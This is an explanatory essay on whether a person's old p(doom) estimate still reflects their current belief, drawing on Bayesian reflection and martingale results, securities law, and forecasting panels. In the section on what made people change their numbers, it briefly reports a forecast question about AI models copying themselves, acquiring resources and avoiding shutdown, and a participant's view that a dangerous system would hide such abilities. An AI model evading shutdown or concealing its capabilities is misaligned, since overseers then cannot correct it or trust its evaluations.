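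Another participant said more bluntly that disavowing an opinion "doesn't erase a bad prediction from your track record". Habryka answered that readers should still trust a forecaster more if he has visibly learned from a mistake. These points are compatible, because a track record includes both the failed prediction and how its author later dealt with it.

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a list of second thoughts. He wrote that he had not properly defended the post's main claim about deference, that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he might drop the one about coherence arguments. In a second list, he gave the positions he still held, including that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. Readers could learn from the two lists what Garfinkel believed after the discussion, but public figures rarely provide a similar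 update on their p(doom).

The participants were arguing about whether Yudkowsky is a reliable forecaster. His old statements are good evidence on that question, even if he has withdrawn them, but much weaker evidence of what he believes now. The nanotechnology forecast, for instance, may reveal something about his judgment, but nobody would cite it to show that he still held the view in 2022. A forecast from 1999 is easier to score than one from 2021, but it is a worse guide to its author's present opinion. Someone judging reliability needs a fair sample of past predictions, while a resolver mostly needs the latest one.

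The same discussion shows that a person's current estimate can be hard to work out even when they write constantly. Yudkowsky had by then published hundreds of thousands of words on the difficulty of alignment, yet readers who knew his work well disagreed about his p(doom). One used 99.99%. Another guessed about 95%, and thought that 99.99% was his estimate "without miracles", which assumes that he is never too pessimistic. A third suggested 96–98%, based on two anonymous survey answers that sounded like him. They could all tell that he thought doom very likely, which was enough to judge whether his estimate was above 50% but not whether it was above 97%.

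Garfinkel also gave an estimate in a footnote, putting the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, "with a lot of volatility in my views". That warning gives anyone who reads the footnote years later reason not to assume he still holds the estimate. A list that recorded only his name and the number would leave the warning out.

### When a company's forecast goes out of date

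US courts have had to decide whether a company misleads investors by staying silent when later events undermine a forecast that was honest and well founded when published. Courts generally recognize a duty to correct a statement that was already false when the company made it, if the company later discovers the error. They disagree about whether there is also a duty to update a statement that was sound at the time.

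In *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990), shareholders sued over Polavision, an instant home-movie system that sold badly. Polaroid had told them in 1978 that the product was costing more than it earned, but had not told them about later signs of how badly it was doing. The federal appeals court in Boston ruled for Polaroid because the company's statement was accurate and remained so. But the court accepted that in special circumstances a statement can have a "forward intent" that people may be expected to rely on, and that the company may then have to say more if things change.

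The appeals court in Chicago took a stricter view in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a case about an engine maker's optimistic statements on its warranty costs. It refused to recognize any duty to update. It reasoned that courts should judge a forecast by what the company knew when it made the forecast, and that later events can't turn an honest prediction into fraud. Two years later, in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats*, the appeals court in Philadelphia held that a jury could find that Quaker should have told investors its published debt target no longer applied. Quaker had published the target while planning to buy the drinks company Snapple, a purchase that would push its debt far above that level.

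The Chicago court's approach would treat a p(doom) as expressing only what the speaker thought that day. The Boston court's approach would treat it as still in force only if the speaker had invited people to keep relying on it, which hardly anyone does with a p(doom). Musk, for example, gave Senator Cruz his estimate without indicating that he would tell people if it changed.

A company's silence about an old forecast is better evidence of its current view than a person's silence about an old estimate. A listed company publishes results every quarter and employs people to check its forecasts against events. If it leaves a forecast unchanged for a year, investors can at least suppose that someone has reviewed it. Musk has no schedule or staff for reviewing his p(doom), and no obligation to update the people who quote it.

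Courts and resolvers also have different questions to settle. A court has to decide who bears the loss when a statement goes out of date, and it can do so by adopting a default rule. The creator of a forecasting question can do the same by asking for a person's latest public estimate, which makes an old number an acceptable answer. But if the question is about what the person believes now, a default rule can't establish what that belief is. In the *Quaker Oats* case, the investors complained that the company had not withdrawn its debt target after it had reason to know it would miss the target.

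## How far should a rational person's probability move over time?

Suppose a researcher put her p(doom) at 10% two years ago, and a resolver knows nothing about her since then. The resolver has a mathematical reason to use 10% as the best guess of what she believes today. If she updates her beliefs only as probability theory requires, then when she said 10%, the average of the probabilities she might later hold was also 10%.

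The result depends on Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when evidence comes in. Imagine that an AI company is about to publish a safety test of its newest system. The researcher thinks the test has an 80% chance of turning up a warning sign if doom is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Before she sees the result, she can list the possibilities:

| | Warning | No warning |
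|---|---|---|
| Doom is coming (10%) | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Doom isn't coming (90%) | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |

She expects a warning with probability 0.08 + 0.18, or 26%. If there is one, her probability rises to 0.08/0.26, or 30.8%, by Bayes' rule. If there isn't, it falls to 0.02/0.74, or 2.7%. Her probability will change either way, but the average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 0.26 × 30.8% + 0.74 × 2.7%, which is the 10% she started with.

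The same is true of any hypothesis H and any evidence E, because E either turns up or doesn't:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

A rational person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might move to. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* that this holds whether she looks ahead to the next observation or the next 100 billion.

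Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, where the average future amount equals the present amount. People who discuss AI risk often use Yudkowsky's name for the result, which is also the title of his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. If a woman fled, her accusers took this as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. By the equation above, if flight makes guilt more likely, staying has to make it less likely.

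### The reflection principle

In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule, which he called Reflection. Suppose you somehow learned that tomorrow your credence in a claim will be *r*. According to van Fraassen, your credence today, given that information, should also be *r*:

P today (claim, given that P tomorrow (claim) = *r*) = *r*

Averaging over all the values that *r* might take gives the martingale result.

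Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone who breaks a rule would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Green and Hitchcock (1994) explain in *Reflections on reflection* that he also thought people who state their own probability are making a commitment, not merely describing themselves. On that view, announcing 10% while expecting to settle on 30% next year is a little like making a promise you expect to break.

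Critics replied with cases in which a person has good reason to distrust their future self. Van Fraassen (1995) acknowledged that most of these resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would impair his judgment. Someone with a phobia of flying may know that they will think a crash is quite likely once they are on board, but this is no reason to think so now. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) therefore describes the original principle as being about learning, or favorable changes of belief in general.

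Reflection concerns how a person's credence today should fit with the credences they expect to have later, so it also doesn't require anyone to stick to an old estimate. If the researcher decides tomorrow that her 10% was badly reasoned, she should change it.

### Predictable worry

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI whenever a company released a better model. This made sense if the progress surprised them, but if they had expected it, they should have been worried already. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith asked which patterns of growing worry are consistent with Bayes' rule.

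A rational person can sometimes predict which way their probability is likely to move, though people often think otherwise. Carlsmith's example is someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote, will be "scary smart". They put doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their p(doom) is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. They can be 80% sure that it will soon rise, but only by 8 points, and there is a 20% chance that it will fall by 32, so the expected change is zero.

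Carlsmith suspects that people often get the 50% wrong. Someone might guess in advance that a scary-smart GPT-6 would put them at only 20%, which makes their overall number 18%. If the real system then frightens them into jumping to 50%, their 18% was never the average of the numbers they would actually come to hold, which was 42%. Such a person can also lose money. They might agree that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them at that point, but it turns out to be worth $50.

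Even a person who thinks doom unlikely can reasonably expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passengers think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. After a mile they will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign, and their risk will rise to 10%, although they will probably survive. Someone who expects AGI within decades, and thinks it carries a small risk that nobody can rule out beforehand, is in a similar position. But the risk rises by only 2 points, so a passenger who sees no sign and jumps to 50% has either learned something else or misjudged the risk at the start.

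### How wide the spread can be

An average of 10% is compatible with later numbers that are very far from 10%. Let *p* be the researcher's probability now and *q* her probability at some later date. Since *q* lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than *q* itself, so the average of *q*² is at most the average of *q*, which is *p*. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is the average of *q*² minus the square of the average:

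variance of *q* ≤ *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

For a probability of 10%, the variance can be at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the standard deviation, its square root, can be at most 0.3, or 30 percentage points. She would reach that limit only by learning the truth, which would move her to 100% with probability 10% and to 0% with probability 90%. Nobody could record the answer after human extinction, but strong evidence could come earlier. The single safety test described above gives a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

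Large increases have firmer limits. Suppose the researcher, now at 10%, had a 30% chance of someday reaching 50%. If we took her probability at the moment she first reached 50%, those futures alone would contribute 0.3 × 50, or 15 points, to an average that has to equal 10. The chance can therefore be at most 20%. In general, the chance of ever rising from *p* to a higher number *x* is at most *p*/*x*. Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

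The same rule applies to decreases if we use the probability of survival. When p(doom) falls from 10% to 5%, the probability of survival rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance of such a rise is at most 90/95.

| Change from 10% | Highest chance that it ever happens |
|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 67% |
| Up to 20% | 50% |
| Up to 50% | 20% |
| Down to 5% | 95% |
| Down to 1% | 91% |

A rational person at 10% can thus be nearly certain that their probability will halve, as long as there is a small chance that it will rise a lot. In the market imagined earlier, on whether a researcher who once said 20% is still above 15%, the chance that she has dropped to 15% or lower at some point could be as high as 94%, even if she is rational. If the threshold were 50%, the resolver could at least put the chance that she had reached it at no more than 40%.

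If an ideal updater's probability is very low, it is very unlikely to rise much. The philosopher David Thorstad once gave a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million. As Carlsmith notes, an ideal updater with that credence could have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raised it above 0.2%. But people's small numbers are probably not so exact. Carlsmith imagines someone who has to state a probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then correct it to one in 10⁴⁰. Taken literally, the correction is a ten-billion-fold increase within seconds, but the person has only picked another tiny number.

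### How much movement to expect

The limits above are worst cases. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) works out how much movement to expect on average. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

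The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single change from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The person knows *p* before the change, so 2*p* − 1 is a fixed number, and *p* − *q* averages zero by the martingale result. The right side therefore averages zero for each change, and so does its sum over many changes.

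Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the identity with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance falls to zero and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

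By the same reasoning, a p(doom) of 10% has an expected total movement of 0.09 by the time the truth is known. Movement is the sum of squared changes, so nine changes of 10 points would add up to this, as would thirty-six changes of 5 points. How much movement to expect in the next two years depends on how much the researcher expects to learn. If she expects to lose a tenth of her uncertainty in that time, the expected squared change is 0.009. That corresponds to a typical change of about 9 points, so even modest learning can make a stated 10% badly out of date.

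The identity still holds if she states her credence only occasionally, because someone who states it every second year looks just like someone who receives two years of evidence at once.

Repeatedly changing one's mind without becoming more certain is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. One reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated the chance that an ideal updater would swing from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so the chance of all ten swings is less than 0.5%. Yet Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, while on others the argument for doom seems oddly specific. Grace suggests that this happens because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind on different days.

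Too little movement is much harder to detect. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win the election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one slightly raises an observer's probability that he will win. If he never makes one, the observer goes from 50% to certainty with almost no measured movement, because the squares of many small changes add up to very little. Someone who has given roughly the same p(doom) for years may therefore be updating correctly, and a resolver can't conclude from the steady number alone that the person is being stubborn.

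### Thresholds

The martingale result gives little help with a threshold question when the threshold is close to the old number.

Suppose a researcher once said 10%. A resolver thinks there is a 70% chance that her estimate is unchanged, a 15% chance that it has risen to 15%, and a 15% chance that it has fallen to 5%. Her expected current estimate is still 10%, with a standard deviation of less than 3 percentage points, so this is a very stable belief. But "Is her p(doom) at least 10%?" has an 85% chance of resolving Yes and "Is her p(doom) more than 10%?" has a 15% chance, even though most readers would treat "at least" and "more than" as equivalent here.

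This happens because so much of the probability is exactly at the threshold. The problem is probably common, since people tend to state round numbers and question writers tend to choose round thresholds. Moving the threshold to 12% would remove the ambiguity about "at least", but it wouldn't make the researcher's actual belief easier to find out.

The average also doesn't settle whether a rise or a fall is more likely. Each row of this table describes a researcher who once said 10% and whose average is still 10%:

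| What she might believe now | Chance of "at least 10%" | Chance of "more than 10%" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (probability 70%), 15% (15%) or 5% (15%) | 85% | 15% |
| 8% (probability 90%) or 28% (10%) | 10% | 10% |
| 12% (probability five in six) or 0% (one in six) | 83% | 83% |

The second researcher is like someone waiting for a disaster that probably won't come. Her estimate usually falls a little over time but might suddenly jump. The third is like the passengers on the river. A resolver who knows only that both women are rational and once said 10% can't tell which of them is now above 10%.

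### Deadlines that stay put and deadlines that move

Time can change a probability even if nothing surprising happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of doom within ten years and that the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving all ten years is 0.9, so the chance of surviving each one is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 98.95%. If five years pass safely, the chance of doom in the remaining five is

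1 − 0.9^(5/10) ≈ 5.1%

Her estimate for the original deadline has almost halved, although she thinks AI is as dangerous as before. If an interviewer asks instead about "the next ten years", her answer is still 10%.

| Safe years since the estimate | Doom by the original deadline | Doom within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 10% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 10% |
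| 9 | 1.0% | 10% |

She had no reason to lower her original estimate in anticipation of this fall, because when she gave it there was also a 5.1% chance that doom would come in the first five years, which would have taken the probability to 100%. The average of the two outcomes is 0.949 × 5.1% + 0.051 × 100%, or about 10%. A resolver only works in futures where people survived, so they should expect the probability in an estimate with a fixed deadline to be lower than originally stated.

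Over one year the effect is about one percentage point, which hardly matters unless the threshold is very close to the estimate. Over five years it can change how the question resolves. For example, a resolver who has Hubinger's figure for "the next decade" would need to know whether a later question keeps the 2036 deadline or starts a new decade.

The risk may not be constant over time. If the researcher thinks that all the danger lies in the second half of the decade, her estimate for the original deadline stays at 10% after five safe years. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay describes someone who is sure that AGI would cause doom but expects AI progress to stall first. That person's probability rises with every year in which progress doesn't stall. A resolver who automatically scaled down old estimates would misjudge both people's current beliefs.

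### Real people and informed observers

Everything so far assumes that the person updates perfectly. Augenblick and Rabin tested this assumption with 3,408 forecasters who estimated the chances of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty could justify. Some people seemed consistently prone to this, since among those who gave many estimates, the ones who moved too much in the first half of a year usually did so again in the second.

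An excess of 20% is fairly modest, but these forecasters were answering questions with deadlines and clear outcomes, so they could find out that they had been wrong. That is much harder for someone with a p(doom). The strength of the evidence matters too. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who follows AI news every day sees a lot of weak evidence, so their number may move more than it should, and it may not move enough when something important happens.

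Reported numbers also contain noise. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a person's answers differ randomly from their real credence, each new answer adds, on average, twice the variance of the error to the measured movement. The researcher from the previous section never changes her mind but might say anything from 10% to 30% on a given day, so two of her answers would typically differ by about 8 points. A resolver comparing them could easily mistake the difference for a change of belief.

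People can also predict which way their beliefs will drift. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst 2023) gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Cohen had no opinion on whether there is a real distinction between statements that are true by definition and those that are true because of facts about the world. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could predict what he would come to think at either university. Choosing one gave him no evidence about the distinction, but once he had chosen, the average of his likely future credences differed from his present credence.

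Dorst argues that such shifts can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning hard to know how to respond to. If you look for a word that completes a puzzle and find one, you know that a solution exists. If you don't find one, you may have missed it, so your confidence that there is a solution should hardly fall. Over many puzzles, your average confidence can predictably rise. An essay on LessWrong, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, disputes this explanation. A resolver doesn't need to decide who is right, because the shifts matter whether or not they are rational. If a researcher gave a p(doom) of 10% and then joined an organization where most people say 40%, it would be reasonable to guess that her number has gone up.

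Even for a perfect updater, the martingale result describes only what she herself should expect, and other people may expect something else. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, consider two people, Anne and Bob, who both follow Bayes' rule but start with different probabilities. They prove that, for a yes-or-no matter, Anne should expect new evidence to move Bob's probability toward hers on average, but not past it, and should expect more informative evidence to bring it closer. Bob should expect the same of Anne's probability.

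In the safety-test example, suppose the researcher's probability is 10% and the resolver's is 30%. The resolver thinks a warning is more likely than she does, at 38% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). He therefore expects her later estimate to average about 13% (0.38 × 30.8% + 0.62 × 2.7%). A resolver who was less worried than the researcher would expect her estimate to fall. The two resolvers could therefore adjust the same old estimate in opposite directions without either making a mistake in probability.

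A resolver who already knows the result of the test should use the estimate for that result instead of averaging over both outcomes. If the test turned up a warning, the best guess for the researcher's present credence is 31%, even though 10% was the right average beforehand. But calculating this requires knowing how likely she thought a warning was with and without doom, and people rarely publish that. In Carlsmith's GPT-6 example, a resolver who had all the numbers would know to expect 50% if the model turned out to be scary smart and 10% if it didn't, but would have to guess if only the 42% had been published.

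## How much do forecasters' answers change when they are asked again?

Bayes' rule allows a rational person's probability to stay the same for years or double within a week, so only data can show how often people revise their estimates of AI risk. The most direct source is a matched panel, a survey in which the same people answer the same question at least twice. Researchers have rarely run one on AI risk. Most repeated surveys use different respondents each time, so they can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

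The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts, is the best-known example. In 2022 and again in 2023, the organizers invited researchers who had published at top AI venues in the previous year. The median chance of extremely bad outcomes was about 5% both times. It would be easy to conclude that AI researchers' views held steady through the year in which ChatGPT became famous. But the list of recently published researchers changes every year, and even if the same people had answered both times, a steady median could hide a lot of individual change. In this invented example, five researchers answer two surveys:

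| Researcher | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% |
| B | 2% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 1% |
| E | 20% | 10% |

Both surveys have a median of 5% and a mean of 7.6%, yet all five researchers have revised their estimates, and A has gone from the least worried to the most. The median can also change when nobody changes their mind. If A and B skip the second survey and two newcomers who both say 20% take their places, the median rises from 5% to 20%.

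### A matched panel on AI's impact

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). They answer a new set of questions about once a month. In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated an earlier question for the first time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the new answers with those panelists gave nine months earlier.

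The question was about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, measured on the "Technological Richter Scale" devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at Level 9, and the rise of humans is at Level 10. Panelists give a probability for each level, and the institute uses these to calculate each panelist's expected level. Someone who gives Levels 7 and 8 a 50% chance each has an expected level of 7.5.

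| Group | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Mean expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Most of these larger changes canceled out in the averages, which moved by less than half a point.

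Allowing a one-point change is generous, since one point separates credit cards from electricity. In 2025 the average expert's answer was 0.68 points above the average member of the public's, so a panelist could have moved from one average to the other and still counted among the 74%.

The institute also reports which single level each person thought most likely. The share of matched experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, so between 15% and 91% of them switched to or from that answer. The figure would be 15% if nobody left that answer, and 91% if all of the original 38% left and a different 53% replaced them. Any two shares from the same group leave a range like this unless the researchers also publish how many people moved in each direction.

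None of these figures is a p(doom), because a panelist who expects AI to cure most diseases and one who expects it to kill everyone could both choose Level 10. In the same round, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, so people who raised their expected level may have become more hopeful. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the following round, in which the institute asked separately about deaths caused by AI.

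The panel at least shows how much informed people's answers to a broad, long-range question changed during nine months of fast progress. One measure of that progress is the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 80% success. When the round opened, the record was an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and by the time the round closed, a new model had passed three hours. Despite such news, about three quarters of the panel stayed within a point of their earlier answers.

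### The persuasion tournament and its follow-up

The institute had collected actual estimates of extinction risk a few years earlier, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various threats to humanity. The group consisted of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the results with the institute. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants had a reason to try to change each other's minds.

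*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over a forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A later journal article, whose abstract is on the Wharton School's page for Philip Eyrikson Tetlock, suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because a forecast for 2100 would not be proved wrong soon enough to embarrass them. If this is correct, people may keep long-range estimates for longer than the evidence justifies, which would make an old estimate a better guide to its author's present belief but a worse guide to the risk.

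However, two groups can stay equally far apart while many of their members revise their estimates, as happened in the institute's next project.

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were mainly AI safety researchers whom the organizers expected to give more than 10%. Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued on an online forum and had one-on-one video calls with someone from the other side. On these calls, each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

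Everyone estimated, at the start and at the end, the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, list all 22 pairs of answers, which makes this the closest thing to a matched panel on p(doom):

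| | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median, before and after | 25% → 20% | 0.10% → 0.12% |
| Mean, before and after | 28.4% → 23.8% | 0.54% → 0.46% |
| People who raised their estimate | 0 | 6, one of them to correct a typo |
| People who lowered it | 6 | 4 |
| People who kept it the same | 5 | 1 |

Of the 22 people in this project, 16 finished with a different number from the one they started with. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a 2025 paper in *Risk Analysis* on this project and a second study, states in its abstract that "neither group changed its long-term risk estimates", which is a fair description of the gap between the groups but not of individual answers. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so even the direction of their change depends on which average one uses.

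The changes varied greatly in size. One concerned participant went from 60% to 30%, and another from 65% to 55%. The six who moved changed their estimates by about 9 percentage points on average. No skeptic moved by more than one percentage point, but some of their changes were large relative to their low starting estimates. One skeptic almost tripled their estimate, from 0.4% to 1.1%, and another cut theirs from 0.1% to 0.02%.

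Their answers can also show how often a threshold question about one of these people would have resolved differently eight weeks later:

| Threshold question | People above it at the start | People above it at the end | People who crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1%? | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| More than 10%? | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| More than 20%? | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| More than 50%? | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, two skeptics crossed the threshold in opposite directions, one falling from 1.5% to 1% and the other rising from 0.4% to 1.1%, so the total stayed the same. Nobody crossed 10%, because nobody who started near it moved. The three who crossed 20% started at 21%, 22.9% and 25%, and none moved by more than 5.4 points. The participant who dropped from 60% to 30% crossed only the 50% threshold.

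These counts come from only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so they can't establish how often AI researchers in general revise their estimates. Participants were also reconsidering the question for hours every week, just after OpenAI had released GPT-4 and while governments were starting to respond to it, but the project lasted only two months. The published results use aliases, so nobody had to defend a change of mind in public.

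### What made people change their numbers

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, including the one who went from 60% to 30%, said governments and the public had reacted to AI more seriously than they expected. A fourth had learned that early humans' record of wiping out related species was less bleak than they had thought. The fifth, who dropped to 55%, now gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. The sixth gave no reason.

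Some skeptics also changed their minds about AI itself. The one who reached 1.1% had begun to worry about a period in which AI systems would have growing control over people without yet being clearly superior. Another decided that AI might become too useful for anyone to keep it out of dangerous settings. But several of the skeptics' revisions had little to do with any new view of the risk:

- One corrected a typo in the original forecast.
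- One halved their estimate from 0.2% to 0.1% after admitting that they had been "hedging up", partly from a dislike of numbers close to zero.
- One raised their estimate after rereading the definition and noticing that a collapse this century followed by extinction later would count. They then lowered it, from 0.3% to 0.2%, after working out that an economy that small would mean the death of at least 85% of the population.
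- One doubled their number because most other participants had given higher ones.

Another skeptic rediscovered the martingale result. They told a discussion partner that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, then realized this meant the forecast was already too low and decided to multiply it by ten. Later they raised it again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", after debating with themselves how many zeros to put after the decimal point.

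Participants also estimated in advance how particular events would change their estimates, and sometimes expected the same event to move them in opposite directions. One question was whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Five concerned participants said this would raise their estimate by 5 to 20 percentage points. Another said it would cut theirs from 60% to 3%, because a dangerous system would probably hide such abilities, so one that showed them openly was more likely to be safe. A resolver who knew that the event had happened and that the person was worried about AI could therefore get the direction of the revision wrong.

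The skeptics had answered a similar question in the 2022 tournament, so their first estimates in 2023 serve as a small re-survey about half a year later. Nine of the 11 were still below 1%. The other two gave 1.5% and 3%, possibly because the new question covered unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. The answers seem very stable, but the organizers chose these people for their low answers, and an estimate could change tenfold and still be below 1%.

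Nobody seems to have asked all 169 tournament participants the long-term questions again. The institute's follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, scores the 2022 forecasts against what has happened since. In episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said he hoped to track beliefs about existential risk over time. He compared this to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has regularly asked for predictions about the US economy since the 1960s.

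### When forecasters choose whether to revise

There is much more evidence on short-term questions. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Participants estimated the chances of events such as a president losing office by a certain date, and could change their answers any time before the question closed. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 of these forecasters and 481 questions, half of which were open for 81 days or less.

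The organizers scored every forecast daily and carried it forward until the forecaster replaced it. Participants knew about this last-statement rule from the start of each season. An outdated number would hurt their score, so they had a better reason to revise than anyone has with a p(doom). Even so, the average participant answered 113 questions and revised their forecast on only 43 of them, leaving the first number in place until the end on the other 70. Presumably some forecasters still believed the numbers they left in place and others had stopped paying attention, but the organizers scored both the same way.

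When forecasters revised their estimates, they moved them by an average of 20 percentage points. Superforecasters moved theirs by only 11, but submitted about five forecasts per question, compared with two for the others. Atanasov and colleagues call it a confirmation when someone returns to a question and enters the same number again. Confirmations made up 19% of the average person's forecasts. That person also made about one revision per question, so revisions outnumbered confirmations by roughly two to one. But these people chose when to return, and probably returned more often when something had happened. Someone who received an unexpected email asking about their old estimate might be more likely to reaffirm it.

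Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, while those who made rare, large revisions were about half a standard deviation less accurate. Forecasters who often confirmed their earlier estimates tended to be slightly less accurate.

Small revisions explain at most part of the accuracy, because people who made them had usually started with a better forecast and so had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores as if everyone had revised 30% less, accuracy got worse. An hour of forecasting training led people to make smaller revisions and become more accurate, but the training didn't include a simple instruction to revise less.

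A confirmation may be a bad sign for accuracy, but it is very good evidence that the person still holds the estimate. If someone revises often, an old number is probably out of date, though perhaps not by much. If they revise rarely and in large jumps, it may still match their current belief exactly or be far from it. These habits are stable. When the researchers randomly divided each person's questions into two halves, the frequency of revision in one half correlated at 0.98 with the frequency in the other, and the size of revisions correlated at 0.79. A person's past revisions could therefore help a resolver judge whether an old estimate is still current, if enough of them are on record.

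The 20-point average would be a poor guide to how far a p(doom) moves. A question about whether a president will lose office within three months can go from uncertain to nearly settled in a week, while three months of news settles very little about the year 2100. A rational person's expected movement equals the expected drop in their uncertainty, so estimates of long-term risk should usually move less. The concerned participants in the 2023 project fit this expectation, moving by about 9 points when they moved at all, though there were only six of them.

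### Separating revision from noise

A typo or a reread definition can change a person's answer without changing how dangerous they think AI is, as some of the skeptics found. Researchers could instead ask people whether they have changed their minds, but the answers can be hard to use. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had worked with their academic opponents on joint studies. About 34% described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One participant objected that scientists' prior beliefs "are not relevant for science".

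A better method is to ask for the number again after a few days, when little has happened, and treat the typical difference as noise. Another is to ask three times at equal intervals. Suppose that each answer contains a random error with variance *N*, unrelated to the other errors, and that real beliefs change by an independent amount with variance *R* each year. Then:

variance of the change over one year = *R* + 2*N*

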